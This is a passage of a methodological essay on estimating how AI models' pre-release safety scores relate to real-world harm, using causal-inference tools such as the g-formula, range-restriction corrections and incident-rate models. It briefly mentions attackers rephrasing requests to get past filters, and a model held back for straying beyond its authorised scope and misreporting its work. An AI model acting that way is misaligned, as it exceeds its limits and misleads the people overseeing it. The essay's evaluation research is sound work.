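An analyst who knows how well the safeguards work does not need L. In the example, the 550 protected bad-scoring models caused 95 harms. Safeguards halve harm, so without them these models would have caused 190. Adding the 90 harms from the unprotected bad-scoring models gives 280 per 1,000, or 28%. The same calculation gives 16% for good-scoring models.

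*Invited Commentary* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) calls a medical version of this approach pragmatic and promising. The medical version takes the effect of treatment from sources such as clinical trials. A developer could similarly estimate a filter's effect by switching it on for a random set of conversations, if that were safe. That study would be much easier than one covering hundreds of models.

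The result depends on the borrowed estimate of how much harm the safeguards prevent. If the analyst assumed 30% when the true figure was 50%, the estimated difference between bad-scoring and good-scoring models would be 8.9 points instead of 12. A trial in ordinary conversations could also overstate how well the safeguards work against determined attackers, who may rephrase a request until it gets past the filter.

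### Several rounds of safeguards

Developers rarely make just one decision. A first filter changes what early customers find, those findings lead to a second change, and the company may keep adjusting the system after release, as OpenAI does with its system prompts. The g-formula extends to this case by following the sequence in order. For two rounds of findings and no safeguards in either, it is

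$$\sum_{l_0}\sum_{l_1} E[Y \mid s, l_0, l_1, A_0=0, A_1=0]\; P(l_1 \mid s, l_0, A_0=0)\; P(l_0 \mid s)$$

The middle term is the probability of each second-round finding among models that had no safeguards in the first round. Using the second-round findings of all models would be wrong, because the first-round safeguards prevented some problems that would otherwise have appeared in the second round.

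With many rounds and many kinds of finding, no dataset contains enough examples of every sequence. Lin and colleagues' software therefore fits a statistical model for each step, then simulates many complete histories under the chosen rule. The rule can also depend on events, as in "add a filter after the first serious finding". However, this flexibility requires more models to be right, and a small error in an early step carries through to the later ones.

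### Misread scores

These calculations assume that the evaluation score is correct. Suppose instead that the test misclassifies 20% of bad models as good and 20% of good models as bad, at random. Of the 1,000 models with a bad recorded score, 800 are actually bad and 200 are good. Without safeguards, their harm rate would be 0.8 × 28% + 0.2 × 16%, or 25.6%. For models with a good recorded score, it would be 0.2 × 28% + 0.8 × 16%, or 18.4%. The difference between the two groups falls from 12 percentage points to 7.2.

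The g-formula and weighting both give 7.2 when applied to the recorded scores, because they remove confounding by the findings but don't correct errors in the score. Forecasts don't need a correction for these errors, as with the shrunken regression slope. To recover the difference between models that really are bad and models that really are good, the analyst has to divide 7.2 by 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, which gives 12.

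The correction for continuous scores, dividing by the reliability, would give a badly wrong answer here. Two independent readings of the same models would have a correlation of only 0.36, and dividing 7.2 by 0.36 gives 20 points. The correction assumes that the error is unrelated to the trait. With two categories the error always depends on the trait, because a bad model can only be misread as good and a good model only as bad.

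### A hidden cause of the findings and the harm

In the main example, the difference was zero after adjusting for L, which at least had a sensible interpretation. If something unmeasured affects both the findings and the harm, the adjusted difference may have no useful interpretation.

Suppose half of the models attract skilled attackers, regardless of score. Among these, limited use produces serious findings for 90% of the bad-scoring models and 40% of the good-scoring ones. Among the rest, the rates are 30% and 0%, so the overall rates are still 60% and 20%. But the rate of harm without safeguards now depends only on whether a model attracts skilled attackers. It is 40% for models that do and 10% for models that don't, which averages to 25% for both bad-scoring and good-scoring models.

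Among unprotected models with serious findings, 32.5% of the bad-scoring ones cause harm, compared with 40% of the good-scoring ones. Among those without serious findings, the rates are 13.75% and 21.25%. After adjustment for serious findings (L), a bad score therefore appears to reduce harm by 7.5 percentage points. This happens because L is a collider, influenced by both the trait and the attackers. A good-scoring model has serious findings only if it faces skilled attackers, while a bad-scoring model can have them without skilled attackers.

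The g-formula still works, although nobody has measured the attackers' interest. It gives 25% for both bad-scoring models (0.6 × 32.5% + 0.4 × 13.75%) and good-scoring models (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 21.25%). Weighting gives the same answer. Both methods have a major advantage over ordinary adjustment here, but only if developers chose safeguards based only on the findings and the score. If developers also noticed the attackers' interest directly and added safeguards because of it, both methods would be biased.

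### Errors in the record of findings

As with capability scores, a mistake in recording L does not cause bias if developers acted on the same faulty record, because adjusting for that record is then enough. Bias can arise when developers knew more than the record shows. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable*, give the example of a doctor who sees how frail an elderly patient is before deciding on a vaccination, while the medical records give only a rough indication of frailty.

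In the main example, suppose that the analyst's records misstate the findings for 20% of models in each direction, while developers acted on the true findings. The g-formula would then estimate harm without safeguards at 22.7% for bad-scoring models and 12.8% for good-scoring ones. The difference would be 9.9 points instead of 12, which may be tolerable. But the estimated benefit of giving every model safeguards, averaged over all models, would fall from 11 points to 4.4.

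The benefit shrinks so much because the records no longer separate risky models from safe ones. Among bad-scoring models with no serious findings on record, 53% of the protected ones actually had such findings, compared with 11% of the unprotected ones, so the analyst would be comparing groups with very different risks. Nab and colleagues show that the bias grows with this gap and with how strongly the confounder affects the outcome. In their setting, weighting and ordinary regression are biased in the same direction, though not always by the same amount.

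### The assumptions and a sensitivity analysis

The 12-point estimate depends on exchangeability, positivity, consistency and non-interference, the four assumptions from the first section. Exchangeability requires the choice to add safeguards to be as good as random among models with the same score and findings. Positivity fails if developers protect every model with serious findings, because the records would then contain no evidence for the 40% harm rate. Consistency fails if a developer would have trained the model differently knowing that no filter was available.

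When analysts use statistical models instead of simple tables, those models must also be correct. The calculation does not cover AI models that developers did not release.

Exchangeability is the most doubtful assumption, because developers often have private reasons for worrying about a model. *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* (Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to check how much such unmeasured causes could change the results. The analyst assumes that an unmeasured cause could multiply or divide the probability of a given treatment by at most γ, then calculates the most extreme results consistent with that limit.

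Applied to the chance of going without safeguards in the example, γ = 1.2 means that this chance could really be anywhere from 21% to 30% for models with serious findings, instead of 25% for all of them. The weights could then be wrong by the same factor. At worst, every harmful case in a group has a weight that is too high or too low by that factor. With harm rates like these, the limits for each group are simply its estimate divided by γ and multiplied by γ:

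$$\frac{28\%}{\gamma} - 16\%\times\gamma \;\le\; \text{difference} \;\le\; 28\%\times\gamma - \frac{16\%}{\gamma}$$

For γ = 1.2, the difference lies between 4.1 and 20.3 points. The lower limit reaches zero when γ² = 28/16, or γ ≈ 1.32, so a hidden cause weaker than that could not explain the whole difference.

An analyst can judge whether 1.32 is large by comparing it with a measured ratio. In this example, 55% of all models go without safeguards, compared with 25% of those with serious findings, a ratio of 2.2. A hidden concern with much less influence than the recorded findings could therefore eliminate the difference, if it were also closely related to harm, so the conclusion that bad scores go with more harm would be fairly fragile.

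### Checking the forecast against later harm

A correct forecast of the harm models would cause without safeguards can look much too pessimistic when a developer compares it with the harm rate among models that never received any. In the example, the correct forecasts are 28% and 16%, but the harm rates among unprotected models are 20.0% and 12.3%.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, call this the subset approach and show that it introduces selection bias. Their alternative stops following each case when its treatment differs from the one in the forecast, then weights the remaining cases to represent all cases. In the constructed example, weighting the unprotected models brings their harm rates back to 28% and 16%. The check relies on the same assumptions as the forecast, so an unmeasured cause of both safeguards and harm could make the check and the forecast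 wrong in the same way. Keogh and van Geloven also cite a review of 13 studies that made forecasts for specified treatments. None of the studies had assessed how well its forecasts performed.

### When a test measures the model and its safeguards together

The discussion so far has assumed a score measured before any safeguards were added. Many published scores are not measured this way, because testers usually reach commercial models through an API (the connection that lets other software use a model), where the provider may screen requests. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), a successor to the AIR 2024 benchmark, tested 14 models on 2,680 harmful prompts. An automated grader gave each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

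OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores of 1.00, entirely because API moderation blocked every prompt before the model could process it. The benchmark scored the other 12 models on their own behaviour, and they ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The results table therefore mixes measurements of moderation systems with measurements of models.

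If moderation blocks a share f of the prompts, and the model's average score on the rest is m, the combined score is

$$f + (1-f)\,m$$

When f is 1, the combined score is 1 whatever the value of m. The two perfect scores therefore don't show how GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 would respond to these prompts without moderation. This matters if real attackers get past the moderation more often than the test prompts did. If it blocked only 80% of their requests, a model with an m of 0.9 would have a combined score of 0.98, and one with an m of 0.5 would have 0.90. The second model would fall short of a perfect score by five times as much as the first, although both had scored 1.00 in the test.

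Moderation can also be mistaken for improvement in the models themselves. On this benchmark, OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.00. These scores are not evidence that GPT-5.5 is safer without moderation, though it may well be.

The perfect scores also reduce the measured effect of the benchmark's new prompts. *AIR-BENCH Live* reports that its new English prompts lowered scores by an average of 0.06 compared with the 2024 prompts. That average includes the two models whose scores could not change because moderation blocked everything. For the other 12, the average fall was 0.07.

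A combined score is still the right measurement for someone who will use the model through the same API with the same moderation. But a system can block every harmful prompt by blocking too much, and *AIR-BENCH Live* did not measure how often the moderation rejected harmless requests. A company that found the moderation too strict might loosen it, and the score would then no longer apply.

Other parts of the deployed system can also change a model's scores. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared models on two benchmarks through an API and through a chat interface. With web search off, the chat versions were less accurate on both. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and on one benchmark it reversed which version did better. These results are about accuracy, but safety scores could change for the same reasons.

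A developer can avoid much of this ambiguity by running each test on both the model alone and the complete system, and recording which safeguards were active. Outside testers often can't switch off a provider's moderation, but they can at least count the prompts it blocked and report the model's score on the rest. This method would not have produced a score for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, because every prompt was blocked.

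## Comparing harms across released models

A developer with separate scores for a model and its safeguards would still need to know how those scores relate to harm. The most direct way to find out would be to record the pre-release scores of many released models and the harm each went on to cause, then regress harm on score. Nobody appears to have published such a study. The closest is the regression in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which related scores to misbehaviour rather than harm and fitted each line to three models from one developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls research on measuring AI's real-world impacts immature and fragmented.

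Comparing harms across models is difficult partly because researchers can observe harm only from models that developers release. The records of harm are also poor, and the released models are few and closely related.

### Outcomes that only released models have

A judge deciding whether to free a defendant before trial wants to know whether that person would miss the court date or commit another crime. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, point out that past records show this only for defendants whom earlier judges freed. Somebody in jail cannot fail to appear and has little opportunity to commit a new crime. Liu and colleagues explain that bail adds another step, because a defendant may be unable to pay it. They also cite research on lending, where tests on approved applicants misrepresented how accurate credit algorithms were for all applicants.

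AI models go through a similar filter. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the company's words, it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Nobody can observe the harm this model would have caused in general use. Releasing a restricted model later doesn't necessarily reveal that harm either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use its Mythos model, then released a version with added safeguards less than three months later. The public version's record doesn't measure what would have happened without those safeguards.

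### How selection hides a score's value

When developers release only models with good scores, the released models' scores vary less, which weakens the correlation between score and harm. Psychologists call this problem range restriction. A university faces it when it checks whether its entrance test predicts success but knows only how the admitted students did.

Suppose that score and harm have a correlation of 0.5 across all the models that developers consider releasing, and scale harm to have a variance of 1. The score then accounts for 0.25 of that variance and everything else for 0.75. If selection halves the standard deviation of the scores, the score's contribution falls to a quarter of 0.25, or 0.0625, while everything else still contributes 0.75. The correlation among released models is

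$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0625}{0.0625 + 0.75}} \approx 0.28$$

If scores follow a bell curve, releasing only the best-scoring 27% of models would halve the spread of scores. Releasing the best 80% would lower the correlation to 0.40.

Scores on some safety tests are bunched together. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 on three sets of prompts from HELM Safety, a collection of five benchmarks, and finds that almost every model passes almost every item. However, easy tests could produce the same bunching without any selection.

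Selecting models by score alone does not change the regression slope if the relationship between score and harm is linear. But halving the spread of scores doubles the slope's standard error for a given number of models. To have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship, a study would need about 29 unrelated models if the correlation were 0.5, and about 100 if it were 0.28.

Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction, usually named after the psychologist Robert Thorndike:

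$$\rho = \frac{(S/s)\,r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2\,(S^2/s^2 - 1)}}$$

Here r is the correlation among the selected cases, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and S is the standard deviation for all cases. With r = 0.277 and S/s = 2, the formula recovers the correlation of 0.5 for all cases. To use it, an analyst needs the scores of models that developers held back and may never have mentioned in public. The formula also assumes a linear relationship between scores and outcomes, with equal scatter around the line at every score. Both assumptions are doubtful for harm, which could rise steeply among the unreleased models.

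If the outcome is binary, such as whether a model caused serious harm, Pfaffel and colleagues recommend multiple imputation. The analyst estimates the probability of harm at each score from the released models, uses those probabilities to draw a random outcome for each withheld model, and repeats this many times. In their simulations, multiple imputation was more accurate than Thorndike's formula. It still assumes that withheld models follow the same pattern as released models with the same score.

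Developers also weigh safety against usefulness. OpenAI's head of safety systems described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding laziness, and said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Trade-offs like this can hide even more of a score's predictive value. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants whose test scores and school grades were unrelated, and admitted the 20% with the highest sum of the two. Among those admitted, test scores and grades had a correlation of −0.71, because anyone weak on one had to be strong on the other. The test's correlation with later success fell from 0.57 to 0.37. Over repeated simulations, correcting for selection on one variable still left the estimated correlation too low by 0.10 on average, while correcting for selection on both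 left it off by only 0.01.

### Release decisions that depend on private judgement

These corrections fail when release also depends on something nobody recorded. In a hypothetical example, 100 models have bad scores and 100 have good ones. Testers have unrecorded concerns about 50 of the bad-scoring models and 25 of the good-scoring ones. Half of the models that concern them would cause serious harm if released, compared with a tenth of the others. If every model were released, the harm rate would therefore be 30% among bad-scoring models and 20% among good-scoring ones.

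Suppose developers release every model with a good score, but release a model with a bad score only if it doesn't worry its testers. Among released models, the harm rate is 10% for those with bad scores and 20% for those with good scores, so a bad score appears to predict less harm. An analyst could adjust for the testers' worries if someone had recorded them.

Without such a record, an analyst can still bound the answer. Anywhere from none to all of the 50 withheld models might have caused harm, so the rate for all bad-scoring models lies between 5% and 55%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) narrows such ranges by assuming a limit on how much the withheld cases can differ from released cases with the same recorded features. If the withheld models were between 0 and 40 percentage points more likely to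 cause harm than the released bad-scoring ones, the range would shrink to 10–30%.

Rambachan and colleagues also calculate a "breakdown" level, the amount of unrecorded influence at which a conclusion no longer holds. In the example, models with bad scores stop looking safer once the withheld models are 20 points more likely to cause harm than the released ones. The researchers applied this method to loan applications at a large Australian bank, where a credit score seemed more accurate for people with higher incomes. Someone who knows how the bank makes decisions can then judge whether unrecorded influences are strong enough to explain that difference.

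Bounds like these require positivity, meaning that some models with each kind of score must be released. If developers withheld every model with bad scores, the records would be compatible with any harm rate from 0 to 100% for those models. An analyst could extrapolate from models with better scores, but the estimate would then depend on the assumed shape of the curve relating scores to harm.

Decision-makers who differ in strictness provide another way to learn about missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. A strict judge frees 60 out of 100, of whom 6 reoffend, and a lenient judge frees 80 out of 100, of whom 14 reoffend. Based on the strict judge's records alone, the reoffending rate if everyone were freed would be between 6% and 46%. The lenient judge's records narrow this to between 14% and 34%, and because defendants were assigned at random, the narrower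 range applies to both groups.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between judges in a method called contraction. It starts with the people a lenient judge released and removes those an algorithm ranks as most dangerous, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. Everyone who remains has a recorded outcome, so the analyst can compare the algorithm's results with the stricter judge's.

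*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows when differences in strictness can give an exact rate instead of a range. In the court example, the lenient judge frees 20 more people and 8 more reoffend, a rate of 40%. This is the rate for all defendants only if the judges' disagreement about a case is unrelated to its risk. That condition fails here because 40% is outside the possible range. Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions needed for an exact rate too strong and also provide bounds.

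AI developers differ in strictness too, but nobody assigns models to them at random. A stricter company may also train its models differently and attract different customers. The method would work better for an app store that randomly assigned thousands of customised chatbots to its reviewers.

### Release thresholds as natural experiments

A fixed release threshold would allow the kind of comparison that Perdomo and colleagues made between pupils just above and below Wisconsin's cut-off. If a developer released every model that failed fewer than 5% of its tests and withheld the rest, a model that failed 4.9% would be nearly the same as one that failed 5.1%, but only the first would reach the public.

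The comparison requires an outcome that can occur on both sides of the threshold. A withheld model causes no harm through public use, so comparing its harm with a released model's would be trivial. An analyst could instead compare total fraud losses among the developer's customers, or study a threshold that separates a limited release from a general one. Either approach would estimate the effect of release for models near the threshold. As Liu and colleagues note, such estimates are only local, so this one would be weak evidence about a model that fails 30% of its tests.

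Developers may also override the threshold. If crossing it raises the chance of general release from 30% to 80%, the analyst can divide the jump in losses by 0.5, as in a trial where some people don't use the model they were offered. This assumes that crossing the threshold affects losses only through release.

Error in the score can help or hinder this comparison, depending on whose score contains it. If the developer acts on a noisy score, chance will put some equally safe models on opposite sides of the cutoff. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) treats this chance variation as random assignment, which works if the analyst knows or can estimate the size of the error.

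*The Devil is in the Tails* (Pei and Shen, 2016) shows that the jump in the release rate at the threshold may disappear when the analyst's score differs from the one the developer used. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and the analyst reruns the tests and gets scores that differ from the developer's by a standard deviation of 2 points. If models are spread evenly across scores, 69% of those with a rerun score of 4% and 31% of those with a rerun score of 6% were released. The release rate falls gradually between these two scores, with no jump at 5%.

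Dong and Kolesár (2021), in *When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?*, find that measurement error causes few problems if the analyst's score still puts every case on the correct side of the threshold and expected outcomes change smoothly with that score. If the threshold is 5%, rounding 4.7% down to 4% meets the first condition, but rounding it up to 5% does not. Analysts can sometimes meet the first condition by dropping the cases closest to the threshold.

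Real release decisions seldom depend on a single score with a fixed cut-off. OpenAI cited several kinds of behaviour as its reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and gave no numerical cut-off. Even with a cut-off, only a few models would fall near it.

### What incident databases count

To measure harm, a researcher would probably start with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on press reports. In October 2025 it contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Editors normally add later reports to the existing incident, so ten articles about one event count as one incident. However, the database includes alleged harms and near misses, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes, so not every incident is a confirmed harm.

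Press attention strongly affects which incidents get recorded. Atherton, an editor of the database, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of the resulting stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample of US-listed firms except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's high count could reflect more dangerous products, more users or more press coverage.

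*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that incident counts are a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. Valid lower bounds can still rank models incorrectly. If the press reports 20 of one model's 100 harms and 10 of another's 200, the model with fewer harms has the higher count. The error may also be differential, because an alarming test score can make journalists look harder at a model. That would create a link between scores and recorded harms even if the score had no relation to actual harm.

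Many reports also cannot be matched to a score. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found that two major databases lacked details such as version numbers. A report that mentions only "ChatGPT" could concern any of several models with different scores. According to MIT, around half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. The victim of a cloned voice usually cannot tell which model produced it.

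Incident severity is also a matter of judgement. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the database's reports. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the severity of ten kinds of harm in each of 10 incidents. Their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' eventual consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts had agreed so little that this is weak evidence of the models' accuracy. Random mistakes about severity would widen the regression's margin of error without biasing the slope, so they are less worrying than press attention that varies with the score.

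### Why a rate needs a measure of use

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that aviation inspired the creators of the AI Incident Database. But aviation authorities know how many flights take off, while outsiders rarely know how much people use each AI model. Suppose one model has 500 million users and 50 recorded incidents, and another has 5 million users and 5 incidents. The first has ten times as many incidents, but the second has one incident per million users, which is ten times the first model's rate of 0.1.

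A regression can account for use by modelling the expected number of incidents as

$$\log E[\text{incidents}] = \log(\text{use}) + \alpha + \beta \times \text{score}$$

so that doubling the use doubles the expected incidents at any given score. Small counts remain imprecise. With 5 incidents, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 1.6 to 11.7, even if reporting is perfect.

The comparison also depends on the unit. An agent that works on a company's servers for a day has more chances to do damage than a chatbot that answers one question, so counting incidents per user could make the agent look worse than counting them per hour would. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats exposure as part of what a study sets out to measure, rather than correcting for it later. It notes that showing a difference in severe crashes between self-driving systems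 takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses miles driven in California as its measure of exposure for self-driving cars. For deepfakes it uses a rougher proxy, the number of GitHub users who have bookmarked the main open-source tools, reduced as the tools age. The method also adjusts for reporting delays and uses Google search trends to separate real changes in risk from bursts of publicity. The search adjustment could remove part of a real increase in harm, because such an increase also leads people to search for news about it.

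*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares indexes of incidents and use, and concludes that use is rising substantially faster than incidents. This could mean that risk per use is falling, or that journalists have stopped reporting familiar kinds of failure. The report calls its incident index very noisy, since it mixes actual harms, lawsuits and attempts at misuse that companies blocked.

### Models that are not independent

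Even perfect records would come from a small set of related models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Across 71 models in one set of benchmark results, the average was 60%, and for two closely related Llama models it was 97%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did some pairs with no obvious connection.

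Harms are probably related as well, because one developer's models often share an app, its users and its moderation. Standard errors that treat such models as independent are too small. If each developer has m models, the standard error of the slope should be larger by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_S\,\rho_e}$$

where ρ_S is the correlation between the scores of one developer's models, and ρ_e is the correlation between the parts of their harm that the score doesn't explain. With 40 models from eight developers, five each, and correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the factor is 1.7. The 40 models then provide about as much information as 14 unrelated ones. The study that needed 100 unrelated models to detect a correlation of 0.28 would need about 290 models from 58 developers.

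Analysts can adjust standard errors for similarity among each developer's models, but the usual formulas are unreliable with as few as eight developers. Wang and colleagues instead resampled whole developers and got a wide interval for the correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of models' knowledge in many languages, lets baseline accuracy and the relationship between size and accuracy vary by model family.

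A regression could similarly give each developer its own baseline level of harm, so that it only compares models from the same company. This removes stable differences between companies, including how closely the press watches them. In the example with 40 models, most of the variation in scores is between developers, so this leaves much less variation in scores. It also leaves less unexplained variation in harm, so the estimate is about as precise as one that pools all 40 models. But a company's newer models may have both better scores and more users, so the analyst would still need to know how much people used each version.

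## What it means for a score to have an effect

Suppose an analyst had perfect records of harm and found that models with better scores cause less of it. Calling this difference "the effect of the score" would be ambiguous, because the phrase can refer to the effect of changing the number in the system card, changing the trait that the number reflects, or replacing the whole model with one that scores better. One of these changes can increase harm while another reduces it.

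### The number, the trait and the model

We write harm as Y(x, t, w), where x is the reported score, t is the latent trait, and w is everything else about the model, such as its capability and price.

- *Changing the reported number* gives Y(x′, t, w). Harm then changes only if somebody acts on the new number.
- *Changing the trait* gives Y(x, t′, w) if the old report stays in place, or Y(x′, t′, w) if the developer runs the test again and reports the new score.
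- *Replacing the model* gives Y(x′, t′, w′), because a different model brings many other traits with it.

In this invented example, a model complies with 10% of harmful requests and receives 100,000 of them a month. One in 100 of the harmful answers that reach users leads to a financial loss. If the reported compliance rate is 8% or higher, the developer adds a filter that blocks half of the harmful answers.

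| Change | Real compliance rate | Filter | Losses per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Yes | 50 |
| A clerk mistakenly reports 5% | 10% | No | 100 |
| Training lowers the rate, and the old report stays | 5% | Yes | 25 |
| Training lowers the rate, and the developer reports it | 5% | No | 50 |
| A more capable model with a rate of 5% replaces the old one | 5% | No | 150 |

The mistaken report doubles the losses because it leads the developer to remove the filter. The training halves them, but only if the developer keeps the filter. The replacement triples them because its harmful answers are better, so three in 100 lead to a loss.

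A regression of harm on score across released models compares different models, so it comes closest to estimating the effect of replacing one model with another. A developer considering more safety training needs to know the effect of changing the trait the score is meant to measure. A regulator deciding whether to make companies publish their scores needs to know the effect of the reported number itself. Perdomo and colleagues estimated this kind of effect for Wisconsin's high-risk labels.

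### Whether one trait does the causing

It only makes sense to ask about changing "the trait" if there is a single trait behind the score. Psychologists have the same problem with scales for things like well-being. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, for example, adds up people's ratings of five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life". The usual justification for a single total is a factor model, which treats each rating as an indicator of one unobserved trait:

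$$X_i = \lambda_i\,\eta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here X is the indicator, η is the trait and ε is the error. The loading λ is how strongly the indicator reflects the trait. If the indicators and the trait each have a variance of 1, and the errors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 imply correlations of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The model fits well if the correlations it implies are close to those in the data.

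VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, argues that a model's good fit does not show that the trait causes anything beyond the indicators. The model describes only how the indicators correlate, and those correlations would be the same whether the trait affected people's health, only one of the indicators did, or none of them did.

VanderWeele's main example is an index of social integration that combines attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends, and marital status. In a study of 76,362 American nurses, the most integrated quarter had 0.79 times the rate of new heart disease of the least integrated quarter. When the researchers looked at the components separately, attending services more than once a week was associated with a lower rate (a ratio of 0.82), while the other three had ratios close to 1. VanderWeele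 acknowledges that confounding may explain the link with religious attendance. A health department that read the overall result as "the effect of social integration" might fund community groups and see no benefit.

In a later talk, *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis* (2024), he adds that two traits can look like one if they influence each other. Factor analyses of questions about anxiety and depression tend to find a single factor, although there is considerable evidence that each condition can cause the other.

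*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) defends the view that latent traits are legitimate causes, and that differences in a trait between people cause the differences in their test answers. It argues that anyone who estimates a trait already assumes that it exists. A test can wrongly rank John above Jane only if there is a true ranking. If intelligence were just the total score on a particular test, a test with different questions would by definition measure something else.

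They do not think a good fit proves the trait exists, and they cite a demonstration that coin tosses, treated as answers to test questions, fit a standard test model perfectly. They also limit their causal claim to differences between people. The data behind a claim like "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" only compare Einstein with other people, although the claim sounds like it is about a cause inside him. Height is different, because a short person can put on platform shoes and reach the same shelf as a tall one. Weinberger later objected that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within each person. Borsboom credited this argument with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind such models are in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015).

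For AI, this limit means that comparing models can inform a decision to replace one with another, but doesn't show what retraining one would do. A comparison of 50 models might show that those with a stronger tendency to refuse cause less harm, without showing that training one of the others to refuse more would reduce the harm it causes. Developers can test this more easily than psychologists can, because they can copy a model, train only the copy and compare the two.

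The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Borsboom and colleagues treat the single trait as a hypothesis and VanderWeele wants researchers to test that hypothesis. He also claims that the causes behind such measures are almost always multidimensional, but a few scales cannot establish that.

### Testing the one-trait assumption

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, show that the assumption has consequences that researchers can check, even though nobody observes the trait. If a treatment affects the indicators only by raising the trait by an amount δ, then each indicator must rise by its loading times δ. Dividing each effect by its loading must therefore give the same number every time:

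$$\frac{E[X_i \mid T=1] - E[X_i \mid T=0]}{\lambda_i} = \delta \quad \text{for every indicator } i$$

If a treatment affects three indicators only through a trait they all share, its effects on them are proportional to their loadings. With loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, effects of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 fit this pattern, because each effect is half its loading. If the effects are instead 0.40, 0.30 and 0, the treatment must have reached the first two indicators by some route other than a trait shared by all three.

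The same rule applies to an outcome such as death. If death is related to the indicators only through the trait, people who later die must differ from survivors on each indicator in proportion to its loading. The analyst doesn't have to adjust for confounders, because under the one-trait assumption they too can be related to the indicators only through the trait.

Estimated effects are never exactly proportional, so VanderWeele and Vansteelandt provide a test of whether the departures from proportionality are larger than chance would produce. The test estimates the loadings from the correlations between indicators, which requires the indicators' errors to be unrelated. A second version avoids this requirement by comparing at least three groups. It checks, for example, that if one indicator differs twice as much as another between groups A and B, it also differs twice as much between A and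 C.

They applied both versions to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, using a survey of older Americans. In an earlier analysis of this survey, people in the top third of scores were 0.74 times as likely to die within four years as people in the bottom third. The separate risk ratios for four of the scale's five statements ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. The ratio for "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" was 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.16.

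A weak link for one statement is not enough to reject the one-trait assumption, because a statement with a low loading should have a weak link, so the test takes the loadings into account. In data from 12,135 people, the test statistic was 57.25 (P = 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹), but it would average 4 if the assumption were true. The second version used data from 10,362 people, divided into four groups by whether they died and whether they had exercised at least once a week. The statistic was 141.73, compared with an expected value of 8.

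These results are strong evidence against a single trait with uniform effects, but they do not show which alternative is correct. Several related traits may affect mortality differently, or the attitudes behind particular statements may matter directly. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt still consider the scale a useful summary of how satisfied people are. With samples this large, the test can also reject a model that is only slightly wrong, so how far the data depart from the model matters as well as the P-value.

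The one-trait assumption sometimes fits the data. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, reanalysed an experiment in which canvassers talked to people about undocumented immigrants. The full conversation raised an index of attitudes by 0.418 and an index of policy views by 0.689. If both indices measure one trait, the policy index responds about 1.55 times as strongly to it, so dividing 0.689 by 1.55 should give roughly the effect on the attitude index. The result is 0.44, close to 0.418. A formal comparison with a model that allowed separate effects found no evidence against the assumption (P = 0.98). However, this was an easy test because attitudes to immigrants and views on immigration policy are so closely related.

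### Safety training that improves only some benchmarks

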